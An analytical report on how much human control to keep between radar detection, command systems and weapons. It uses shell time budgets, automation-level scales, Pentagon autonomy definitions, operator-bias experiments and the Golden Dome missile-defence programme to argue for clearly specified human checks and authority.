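# Human Control and Automatic Triggers between Radar, Command Systems and Weapons

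## From radar detection to weapon: the steps and the people

Radar detects shells, missiles and aircraft by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. Armed forces connect their radars to command posts, sirens and weapons, and for each connection someone has to decide how much the machine does without human involvement. An officer may read each report before anyone acts on it, an operator may supervise a weapon that fires automatically and can stop it if necessary, or the sequence may run too fast for anyone to intervene.

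People once did far more of this work. During the Second World War, radar operators with anti-aircraft batteries near the front noticed that they could track mortar bombs in flight, and armies later built radars to do this. A counter-battery radar tracks a shell and calculates the position of the gun that fired it. With Green Archer, an early British set, the operator watched for a bomb to cross a thin, fan-shaped beam, tilted the antenna upward, and waited for the bomb to cross again. An analogue computer then traced the bomb's path back to the mortar. Modern radars steer their beams electronically and track many objects at once, and the operator now mostly reads the computer's results.

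### Following one shell

Suppose a howitzer fires a single shell at a military base whose radar covers that direction. Any response involves seven steps: detection, tracking, classification, calculation of origin and impact, report, decision and action.

The radar receiver picks up an echo, and the software counts it as a detection if it stands out enough from the background noise. Once the radar is running, a person adds little to this step, apart from having chosen where to point it and being able to recognise a fault.

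A single echo gives little more than an object's position. The computer joins repeated detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion, and needs at least several seconds of flight to do this well. On some older radars, operators tracked objects by hand. Today an operator can at most notice that a track looks wrong, for instance because the software has joined echoes from two different objects.

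Classification sorts the tracks by type of object. Speed and the shape of the path separate aircraft from shells fairly well, because an aircraft can turn and climb, while a shell without an engine can only slow down and fall. Radar cannot tell a friendly shell from a hostile one of the same type, because they produce similar echoes. A person at the screen may know something that the radar cannot measure, such as where a friendly battery is firing that morning.

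The calculation of origin and impact is where the machine most clearly outdoes the person. Leave out air resistance, assume flat ground, and say that the track puts the shell 1,000 metres up, moving forward at 300 metres a second and upward at 150. Its height after t seconds is then

h(t) = 1,000 + 150t − 4.905t²

The shell's height was zero 5.6 seconds ago, when the gun fired it from a point 1.7 kilometres back along its path, and will be zero again in 36.2 seconds, when it lands 10.9 kilometres ahead. Drag and wind affect real shells, so the computer calculates the flight in small steps instead of solving one equation, but the principle is the same.

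In this example, if the gun stands on a hill 100 metres high and the calculation assumes flat ground, the computed firing point is off by about 150 metres. Operators used to correct for this by reading the height off a paper map, recomputing the firing point, and repeating both steps until the result stopped changing. The correction now uses digital terrain data. An error of one metre a second in the upward speed shifts the firing point by 8 metres and the landing point by 53, because the landing point is much further from the part of the flight that the radar observed. The radar can therefore locate a gun accurately enough for return fire while giving a much less accurate prediction of where the shell will land and who is in danger.

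The report is a message that gives the gun's location, when it fired, what type of weapon it seems to be, and where the round will land. A person could hold the message back, correct it, or add information the radar lacks. Part of this work is now automated too. The Franco-German-British radar COBRA, for example, groups several guns into one battery and gives the battery's centre and extent.

Then a person or a machine must decide what to do. Software can list which friendly guns are in range and rank them. A person may have information or authority that the software lacks on whether civilians live next to the hostile gun, whether it has probably driven off already, and whether the rules in force allow a shot. The action comes last, and the same track can be used to sound a siren for the people near the landing point, launch an interceptor against the shell, and fire on the gun.

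These actions have different deadlines. The siren and the interceptor are useful only during the 36 seconds before impact. Counterfire on the gun is useful until the gun crew leaves, even after impact. Lack of time may therefore justify automating the siren but not the counterfire, though both start from the same track.

### Automating the report and automating the shot

Two of the seven steps, the report and the action, send something out, and armed forces can automate either without the other. Reporting is manual when a person composes and sends the message, semi-automatic when the machine prepares it and a person releases it, and automatic when the machine sends it by itself.

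None of these terms specifies what the recipient does with a report. Some armies let the radar unit send target details directly to the guns and order them to fire, while others have it report to a headquarters that decides whether to fire. An automatic report may go to a headquarters where an officer considers it for ten minutes and takes no action. Conversely, a soldier may type out each report by hand and send it to a battery with standing orders to fire at every location it receives, so nobody judges the individual shot.

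Writers on the subject describe human control over the action in terms of a loop. A person is *in* the loop if the action cannot happen until that person approves it, and *on* the loop if the action goes ahead by itself but the person supervises and can stop it. People are *out* of the loop if nobody can intervene in time.

The last of these depends on the time available as much as on the equipment. Suppose an interceptor system needs 8 seconds to form and display a track, and the interceptor must launch 10 seconds before impact. If the radar first sees the shell above 36 seconds before impact, the supervisor has 18 seconds to object. If it first sees a mortar bomb 20 seconds before impact, the supervisor has 2 seconds and is hardly on the loop, even though the stop control still works. A reviewer who is told that a human supervises the system should ask how many seconds that human has to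 object against the fastest threat the system will meet.

An operator can also approve a strike without exercising much judgment. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement by the United States delegation to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes that a machine recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation used this to argue against making operator control the test, and in favour of judgment that people build into the system beforehand. The observation is right even if one rejects that conclusion. Meaningful approval depends on whether the person has time, information that the machine lacks, and real freedom to refuse.

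### False alarms and missed attacks

A person is in the chain mainly to catch two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report, warning or shot made in response to an attack that is not happening, such as when the detected object is a bird, a friendly shell or an airliner. A missed attack is a real attack that produces no report, warning or shot in time to be useful. This can happen because the radar fails to detect a shell, or because an officer holds the report for a minute and the people under the shell get no warning.

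With a given radar and given software, reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks, and vice versa. If the software requires a stronger echo or a longer track before it reports an attack, false alarms fall and missed attacks rise. Engineers express both errors as rates, which can mislead people who forget how rare attacks are. For example, a radar might track 10,000 harmless objects and 10 hostile shells in a month. If it wrongly reports one in a thousand of the harmless objects and correctly reports nine of the shells, it produces 10 false alarms and 9 true ones, and misses one attack. More than half of its reports are then wrong, despite a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent.

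A second check by a person can improve on this only if the person uses information other than the track, such as a telephone call to the friendly battery, a flight plan or a camera. Someone who has only the computed symbol that the software also uses adds little except delay.

How serious an error is depends on what the report triggers. A false alarm may sound a siren and send people to shelter unnecessarily, or it may lead to a shot that kills a friendly crew. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs autonomy in American weapons, uses the term "unintended engagement" for the worst case, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not as reaching the lowest possible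 risk by never engaging anything.

### SAGE and the first meaning of "semi-automatic"

Air defence had to divide this work well before anyone described human control in terms of loops. In the Battle of Britain, radar stations telephoned their sightings to control rooms, where staff merged them into tracks on a large map and directed fighters by radio. The information could be five minutes old. The defenders could tolerate that delay when a bomber flying at 360 kilometres an hour covered 30 kilometres in five minutes, but a jet bomber at 970 kilometres an hour covers about 80.

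After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a committee under the physicist George Valley studied the air defence of the United States. It concluded that bombers could evade widely spaced radars by flying low, and that the remedy was a very large number of stations with overlapping coverage. People working by telephone could not combine so many reports quickly enough, so a computer would have to receive the radar data directly.

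The result was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, whose first direction centre opened in June 1958. Each centre held an AN/FSQ-7, an IBM machine that filled a floor of about 2,000 square metres and had two computers, so that one could run while technicians serviced the other. The computers turned radar data into tracks, combined them into one picture of the sky, and calculated which defences were within range of each target. Human operators identified the aircraft, pointed a light gun at a target on the screen to call up more information, chose one of the available defences and ordered the attack. The system then sent the order to the defence site by teleprinter.

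"Semi-automatic" in this first sense described a division of labour across the whole chain, with computers merging and calculating and people identifying and assigning. In reporting today, the word is closer to meaning that a person confirms whatever the machine proposes, a difference that matters when reading older documents.

During SAGE's lifetime, later additions sent tracking data straight to Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles and to the autopilots of some interceptor aircraft, correcting their course in flight without an operator. People still chose the target but no longer steered these missiles and aircraft. The Sky Shield exercises suggested that, even with SAGE's computers, the defence would have stopped only about a quarter of the attacking bombers. Merging radar data quickly helps only against aircraft that the radars detect and the weapons can reach.

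### Ten levels and four stages

Twenty years after SAGE opened, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the scale that later writers have used most. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), their study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced it to rank the ways a person and a computer can share one decision. The table applies the later, shortened form of the scale to choosing which friendly battery fires on the howitzer.

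| Level | What the computer does | Fire on the howitzer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer picks a battery from a map |
| 2 | Lists all options | The screen shows every battery in range |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The screen shows the best-placed batteries |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows one battery as the recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The officer presses a key and the fire order goes out |
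| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out after 20 seconds unless the officer cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The order goes out and the officer sees a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look the order up in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The officer sees a notice for some orders |
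| 10 | Acts and takes no account of the person | The officer sees nothing and can stop nothing |

A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6, provided they have enough time to veto the action. From level 7 upward, people are out of the loop for that action, though they may learn something for the next one. If the officer fails to respond because of a distraction or a lost connection, nothing fires at level 5, but the order goes ahead at level 6.

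A single automation level can describe one decision, but not a chain of seven steps. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the shell example, detection and tracking belong to the first stage, classification and the calculation of origin and impact to the second, the choice of a response to the third, and the siren, interceptor or gun to the fourth. The report is the handover between analysis and decision. Sending it is also an action with its own level, which is 5 when a person must release the message and 7 or above when the machine sends it alone.

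The label "automated radar system" is accurate but gives an official very little information, because two arrangements with the same radar can differ widely in how automated each stage is. In counterfire through a headquarters, the first two stages run almost without people, the decision is at level 3 or 4, and the action requires an order. With a siren that sounds whenever the predicted landing point falls inside the base, all four stages run at about level 7.

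Automation is also uneven within weapons, as Firlej and Taeihagh point out. They divide a weapon's functions into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Many precision-guided munitions travel and detonate by themselves but do not choose what to hit. Samsung's sentry gun found targets with motion detectors, but a person had to fire it. Firlej and Taeihagh also distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on how far people can trust its performance. An officer who approves each fire order has direct control. If the officer instead sets the map zones and accuracy limits for an automatic order in advance, that control is only indirect and depends on having foreseen the situation in which the order goes out.

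### The Pentagon's three categories

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive sorts weapons by who selects the target rather than on a ten-point scale. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system, once active, is intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised autonomous* system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

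A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if machines carry out nearly every step in the shell example. The machine may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the missile in, as long as the operator still chooses the target.

Selection has a narrow meaning in the directive, however. An operator may select a specific group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or model of aircraft. If an officer gives a battery a standing order in the morning to intercept any round that comes toward the base, the officer has not selected a target in this sense, because no round is in the air yet. On a plain reading, a battery that then fires by itself is autonomous, however carefully the officer prepared the order.

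The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to a radar that just sends reports automatically. It also excludes unguided munitions, but does not specify what that means for a howitzer that fires ordinary shells on an automatic order.

The same machine can fall into any of the three categories, depending on how its operator uses it. An interceptor battery at the base is semi-autonomous if the operator must pick each incoming round before the battery fires. It is operator-supervised if the operator switches it to automatic and watches with time to stop it. If the operator walks away instead, it fits only the broad autonomous category. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the real example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed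 it with an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop.

Part of the difficulty is that the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do, so a weapon that can select targets but is under orders not to seems to meet both definitions. The directive partly resolves this overlap by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous when determining who must approve it. The category on a data sheet is still weak evidence of how a unit uses the weapon in practice, so a reviewer also needs the operating orders.

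The phrase "human in the loop" is also an unreliable guide. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, and that the phrase did not appear in the department's policy. The 2023 text also omits it, calling instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has since appeared in unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop rather than in it. In the same report,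 a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves open which decisions are critical.

The definitions are being revised. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The new text was still not public in late September. That month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia forced several safeguards out of a proposed UN framework on autonomous weapons, including a requirement that humans review the targets AI selects.

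## Deciding how much to automate each step

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed dividing work between people and machines by giving each task to whichever does it better. As machines improved, a simpler rule took hold, which was to automate everything possible. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory review of automation in air defence, explains that this simpler rule leaves operators with only the tasks that engineers found too hard or too expensive to automate. Those tasks may not add up to a job that anyone can do well.

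Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who proposed the four-stage model, would keep people active in some steps even where full automation would in theory perform better. According to Hawley and colleagues, the three choose a level of automation by considering how reliable it is, how serious its failures are, and how it affects operators' workload, alertness, trust and skills. Those questions suit an engineer designing a system, but an official judging an existing arrangement can start with more concrete ones: how much time there is, how many tracks arrive together, whether anyone can undo the action, how many friendly or civilian objects are nearby, and whether a person has information that the machine lacks.

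### Five considerations

The first factor is how long the action stays useful, because that time may be too short for a person to approve it. The second is the number of tracks, since an operator who can check one track in time may be unable to check ten.

If a check is feasible, it is worth more when nobody can undo the action. A headquarters can correct a wrong report with a second message, and people can leave the shelter after a false alarm. Nobody can call back a shell, although crews can destroy some interceptors in flight. For a few actions, the inability to undo them outweighs any gain in performance. Hawley and colleagues give the example of nuclear missiles, which they say no computer should launch without human consent.

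The more friendly and civilian objects there are in an area, the more errors a given error rate produces. Suppose software wrongly labels one harmless aircraft in a thousand as hostile. Along a stretch of coast with one flight a day, this would happen about once in three years, but under an air route with 500 flights a day, it would happen every other day. The same software may be acceptable for automatic fire on the coast but not under the air route.

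The last consideration, whether a person has information that the machine lacks, can change, because staff can sometimes enter that information beforehand. If an officer's main contribution is knowing that a friendly battery will fire at nine o'clock, staff can enter the battery's position and firing times into the computer at eight. The officer then has less to add at nine, provided the battery keeps to its plan.

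These considerations can conflict. For example, there may be no time for a person to check an irreversible action in airspace full of airliners. Human approval will not work in that case, but that does not make automatic action acceptable. It may be better to give up the action or change the system to allow more time.

### A time budget for one shell

Suppose a shell flies for 30 seconds and a radar detects it at the start. The radar needs 6 seconds to build a track and calculate where the shell came from and where it will land. The warning takes 2 seconds to send, and people near the landing point need 10 seconds to reach cover. That leaves 12 seconds for a human check.

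In a notional example of return fire, the friendly battery needs 60 seconds to aim and load, its shells fly for 30 seconds, and the enemy gun stays where it is for four minutes.

| | Siren | Fire on the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and calculation | 6 s | 6 s |
| Message | 2 s | 2 s |
| Response | 10 s to reach cover | 90 s to aim, load and hit |
| Total without a check | 18 s | 98 s |
| Deadline | 30 s, when the shell lands | 240 s, when the gun leaves |
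| Time left for a check | 12 s | 142 s |

Suppose a proper check takes 15 seconds. The siren then sounds 23 seconds into the flight, and people have 7 seconds to do something that takes 10. Some can still lie flat, but the warning has largely failed. For the return fire, the same check uses 15 of the 142 spare seconds.

The check makes the return fire miss only if the gun leaves between 98 and 113 seconds after firing. A gun that leaves earlier escapes even if the order to fire is fully automatic, and one that stays longer is hit with or without the check. Anyone who proposes removing the check to save time should therefore be able to show how often enemy guns leave within that 15-second interval.

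The same detection can thus justify level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the siren, which sounds without approval, and level 5 for the return fire, which needs approval. A veto period before the siren would be worse than sounding it at once, even if it fit into the 12 seconds, because it would leave people less time to get to cover. An operator can stop a false alarm after it starts, so there is little reason to delay the siren.

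The 12-second limit also applies to every check, not just the average. If checks take 12 seconds on average, roughly half will take longer, and those warnings will come too late. A reviewer should ask how long the slowest checks take, preferably measured at night with a tired crew.

Armed forces can also gain time elsewhere in the time budget. Putting shelters 5 seconds away instead of 10 raises the time left for a check to 17 seconds, which is enough for the 15-second check. Detecting the threat earlier also leaves more time. MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says* reports that in October 2026 Sean Gainey, a retired general who led the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, called for more early warning from space to give military personnel more time to respond. More sensors and nearer shelters cost money, whereas removing the human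 check appears to cost nothing, which may be one reason why discussion so often focuses on the check.

### How many people the checks need

The time budget for one shell holds only if an operator is free to look at it. If ten tracks a minute need checking and each check takes 15 seconds, every minute brings 150 seconds of work, which requires two and a half operators. Two operators can clear only eight tracks a minute, so the backlog grows by two a minute. After five minutes, ten tracks are waiting, and a new one waits 75 seconds before an operator looks at it.

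Three operators can keep up on average, but tracks arrive at uneven intervals. If they arrive at random and the length of a check varies widely around 15 seconds, the standard formula for queues, which call centres also use, gives an average wait of 21 seconds with three operators and about 3 seconds with four. Three operators would therefore miss the 12-second limit for most shells.

An armed force can reduce operators' load while keeping some human checks. Software can combine ten shells from one battery into a single decision. It can also settle the clear cases and pass on only the doubtful ones. If ten tracks arrive each minute and eight are clear, two remain for an operator to check. At 15 seconds each, they take half of the operator's time. But doubtful tracks take longer to check than clear ones, and at 30 seconds each they take all of it. An operator who sees only doubtful tracks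 may also lose the sense of what a normal one looks like.

The choice of which weapon should fire at which target is even harder to leave to people. There are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten interceptors to ten missiles, one each. No operator can compare them all, so a computer has to propose the assignment. A person can still decide whether to engage the missiles as a group, rather than deciding separately on each of the ten.

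### What experiments show about operators

People may check poorly even when they have enough time and staff. Automation bias can lead operators to act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

Few experiments have tested this on soldiers. One of them, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. In May 2025, 236 cadets each classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether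 the advice was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey that used the same task in nine countries.

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, in 6.5 per cent of cases against 11.6. (The paper's table of summary statistics gives higher figures, 14 and 23 per cent, with a similar ratio.) The cadets switched more often after advice from an extensively tested adviser (8.5 per cent of cases) than from one still being tested (4.6 per cent), but it made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person. The public's rate hardly varied with the amount of testing or the type of adviser. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong advice from the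 algorithm in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the machine more appropriately, and suggest military education as a possible reason, though they say they cannot prove it.

Another possible explanation is that the cadets switched less because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds, before any advice, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. This explanation would still favour training, but training in recognising aircraft more than education about AI.

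The set-up also made it relatively easy to resist bad advice. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an operator at a radar console usually sees the computer's label first. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for anyone to get bored, and no lives depended on the answers. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited took part. The results are encouraging about the judgment of young officers, but they are little evidence of how well a crew would judge advice in the sixth hour of a night shift.

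As the software improves, operators may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. An operator who has seen the computer get 999 tracks right has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Hawley and colleagues report a similar result from experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman: the more reliable the automation, the more harm it does when it fails. Kahn and colleagues also cite research finding that the most effective countermeasures are designs that make people verify the machine's output independently.

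Operators also struggle to stay alert through long periods without events. Hawley and colleagues cite vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Some designers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can fill in a log without thinking. If a radar produces 19 reports a month, true and false together, its operator has to make a decision about once every 38 hours, or in roughly one of every five eight-hour shifts. The same operator may then face ten tracks a minute in an attack. Staffing for the attack leaves people idle for weeks, which prepares them poorly for it.

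Hawley and colleagues report evidence that operators who only monitor a system also notice abnormal situations later and need more time to take the right action than people who have been controlling it themselves. The researchers give no measured takeover time for air defence crews, and a figure from another occupation would be a poor substitute, but the time budget must still include one. If an operator needs 5 seconds to look up, find the right track and understand the situation, a 12-second allowance shrinks to 7. An armed force that relies on human intervention should be able to produce its own measurements from exercises in which the crew did not know when the attack would come.

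The harm from passive monitoring also depends on which step the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, published in *Ergonomics*, reports an experiment in which people performed a simulated control task with different amounts of automation. When the computer chose among the options, operators had less work and understood the situation better, although overall performance improved only slightly. When person and computer drew up the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. The task was not military, so these results are better treated as a reason to test each arrangement than as a rule about air defence.

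Operators who rarely control a system by hand also lose the skill to do so. Hawley and colleagues recommend training in manual operation before automatic operation, with regular simulator sessions to maintain manual skills. They acknowledge that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has yet discovered. Operators often remain responsible for the outcome after a step is automated. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors is especially problematic when society still holds them responsible.

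### Consent or veto

If a person remains involved, the designer must choose between consent, where the system acts only if the person approves (level 5), and a veto, where it acts unless the person objects (level 6). The West Point experiment does not settle which is better, because its respondents had to choose a final answer themselves and no machine acted on their silence.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 980 right and 20 wrong. Distraction or overload causes the operator to miss one in ten of each kind, but the operator judges the rest correctly. If every action needs the operator's consent, 98 right actions never happen and no wrong ones do. If actions go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, all 980 right actions happen, but so do 2 wrong ones. For sounding a siren, the veto is plainly better. For firing at an aircraft, 2 wrong shots may be worse than 98 missed opportunities,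 particularly if another battery can still engage the target later.

If the operator also accepts one in ten of the wrong recommendations they do look at, about 2 more wrong actions go ahead, whether the system requires consent or only allows a veto. Requiring consent guards against inattention but not against automation bias, for which the remedies are independent information and training.

### The argument from speed

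Many people in defence now argue that human decisions have become too slow. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the case most fully. It argues that AI can cut the time for observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An enemy that removes the person from its own cycle therefore gains an advantage that better tools for analysts cannot offset. The article applies this argument only to certain decisions in certain environments, and accepts that people should keep making most of the others.

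Its figures come from computer security, where one industry tracker found that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Human review in that field is competing with attacks that get faster each year. But gravity and air resistance set a shell's flight time, so an enemy who decides faster does not shorten it. Faster enemy decisions affect the defender less directly: more weapons may arrive together, or the gun may leave its position sooner. Each of these changes one number in the time budget or the load calculation, so an official can ask which number has changed and by how much.

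The case for speed is stronger against drones, since they are cheap enough to arrive in large groups. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects people to begin in the loop and eventually end up outside it, according to *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026). He sees trust as the main obstacle, since crews need it when they have only seconds to act. His company sells weapons for this purpose, so he is not a neutral witness. He also says that directed-energy weapons cause little collateral damage and save scarce interceptors. Where that is true, a mistaken shot does less harm and wastes less, so more automation is easier to justify.

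The Cipher Brief article also raises a problem for supporters of human control: there is little point in having the machine if the reviewer repeats its work, and little point in having the reviewer otherwise. This is too strict, because a check can be much shorter than the work it checks. Nobody can recalculate a trajectory in 12 seconds, but an operator can see whether a friendly battery has reported firing from the calculated firing point. The article is right, however, that someone should be able to say exactly what the human does, for example "the operator compares the firing point with the list of friendly guns" rather than "an operator reviews the track".

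Critics of faster decisions worry about the consequences of machine error. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. He argues that without these measures, AI may speed up crises and leave fewer chances to calm them. Mandatory verification would do little harm when there are two minutes to spare before return fire, but for an interceptor that must launch within seconds, it would in practice mean not firing. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the incoming missile would hit and what else is in the air.

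Some defensive failures are not caused by slow human reactions. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) recounts an example from December 2023, when drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected the drones but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. A faster computer would not have helped, because no one had decided what it was allowed to do.

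### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

The largest current plan to adjust the level of automation to the threat is Golden Dome, a programme to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. President Trump announced it by executive order in January 2025, and the Pentagon now puts its cost at $185 billion. Its command system is meant to combine data from sensors on the ground and in space and direct several layers of interceptors, some in orbit.

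Gopalaswamy and Dant quote Golden Dome's manager, General Michael Guetlein, as telling a conference on 14 September 2026 that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation." Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*, reported that he had called in April for a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated".

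Others want more automation. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, says hypersonic and massed attacks require command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, wants to replace separate systems that wait for human decisions with an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

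Guetlein's sliding scale has much in its favour over such a fixed setting, because no single setting suits both peacetime and a large attack. In peacetime the sensors see test launches, space rockets and debris, real attacks are extremely rare, and a mistaken interception could start a conflict. There are few tracks, so people can look at each one. In a large attack there may be hundreds of missiles and only seconds to assign interceptors. Laboratory research gives the sliding scale some support. Hawley and colleagues report a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people performed better when the division of work could change during the task than when it was fixed.

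The case for automation is weaker for the first version of the system. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that this version, due by 2028, will concentrate on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", with the full version due by 2035. An attack by a small nuclear power would probably involve far fewer missiles than one by Russia or China. Lack of time may still require automation, but the argument from thousands of simultaneous tracks applies mostly to the full version.

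Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and accept that no human chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in the available time. They object that Guetlein described a slider "without deciding who moves it". Someone has to determine that the threat has accelerated. Someone also has to decide which engagements the system may then carry out alone, which it must refuse, and what it does with a track that could be either a launch or debris. They add that an adversary might learn what moves the slider. In their view, these are questions of authority as much as engineering, and nuclear command has dealt with similar ones through doctrine and law.

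Choosing the evidence that triggers the switch to automatic is the hardest part. If the system switches whenever it holds more than 30 hostile tracks, a software fault that creates 40 false tracks would also take control away from the people who might have noticed the fault. The evidence should therefore come at least partly from outside the sensors and software that will control the shots, for instance from a different type of sensor or from intelligence about the enemy's preparations.

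An orbiting interceptor designed to hit a missile during its ascent can reach it only while the engine is burning, which lasts a few minutes at most. Finding a commander, briefing them and persuading them to switch the system to automatic mode may take longer than that. The commander could instead make the switch before any launch, on signs of a crisis. The system might then stay in automatic mode for days, at a time when both sides are nervous and a mistaken shot would be most dangerous. Its supervisors would spend those days watching a quiet screen, a task people do poorly.

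Crews also need a rule for returning to human control. Sheridan uses the term "trading control" for handing a task to a computer and possibly taking it back later, as a Patriot crew does when it switches between semi-automatic and automatic mode. He treats the handovers in both directions as the central problem. In a crisis, an officer who returns to human control too early may be blamed for a missile that gets through, while one who waits too long may never have to explain the delay. A time limit would reduce the pressure to stay in automatic mode, because that mode would end unless a commander renewed it.

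Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them, using Israel's automatic public warnings as a model. Those warnings are a useful model for rehearsal but less so for consequences, because a false warning sends people to shelters, while a false interception may destroy another country's rocket. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that the usual standard of meaningful human control assumes too much step-by-step supervision, and suggest that people should command machines much as officers command subordinates, by setting the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk and leaving the execution to the machines.

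This describes fairly well what a commander does when switching Golden Dome to automatic. But military command of this kind depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order and use their initiative when circumstances change. Hepworth and colleagues themselves find that machines meet a number of its principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant might hold fire because the situation no longer resembles the one in the order, but a computer needs a condition that someone wrote beforehand. The commander's intent therefore has to be turned into specific criteria, and people have to test these before relying on them.

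Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Golden Dome has such criteria. According to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*, Guetlein said that the programme deliberately keeps most of the architecture from the public but shares it with its stakeholders. He also said that the programme had successfully tested its command-and-control capability in December 2025 and again in summer 2026, and that he expected an operational capability in summer 2028. Legislators with access can ask whether those tests included a switch from human to automatic control, who ordered it, and what evidence that person had.

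## Drawing zones on the map that trigger or block reports

Golden Dome's criteria are secret, but the US Army has published the criteria that its counter-battery radars apply, which are areas on a map. Suppose a commander decides that a brigade must not lose a certain bridge. The staff draw a zone around the bridge and send its corner points to the radar. The radar's computer then compares the predicted landing point of every shell it tracks with that zone. If the point is inside, the radar automatically sends a request for fire on the gun that fired the shell, ahead of all its other reports.

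A zone of this kind is a trigger criterion, a condition set in advance for an automatic report, warning or shot. The computer tests only whether a calculated point lies inside a boundary. Only the people who drew the zone know why the bridge matters and for how long.

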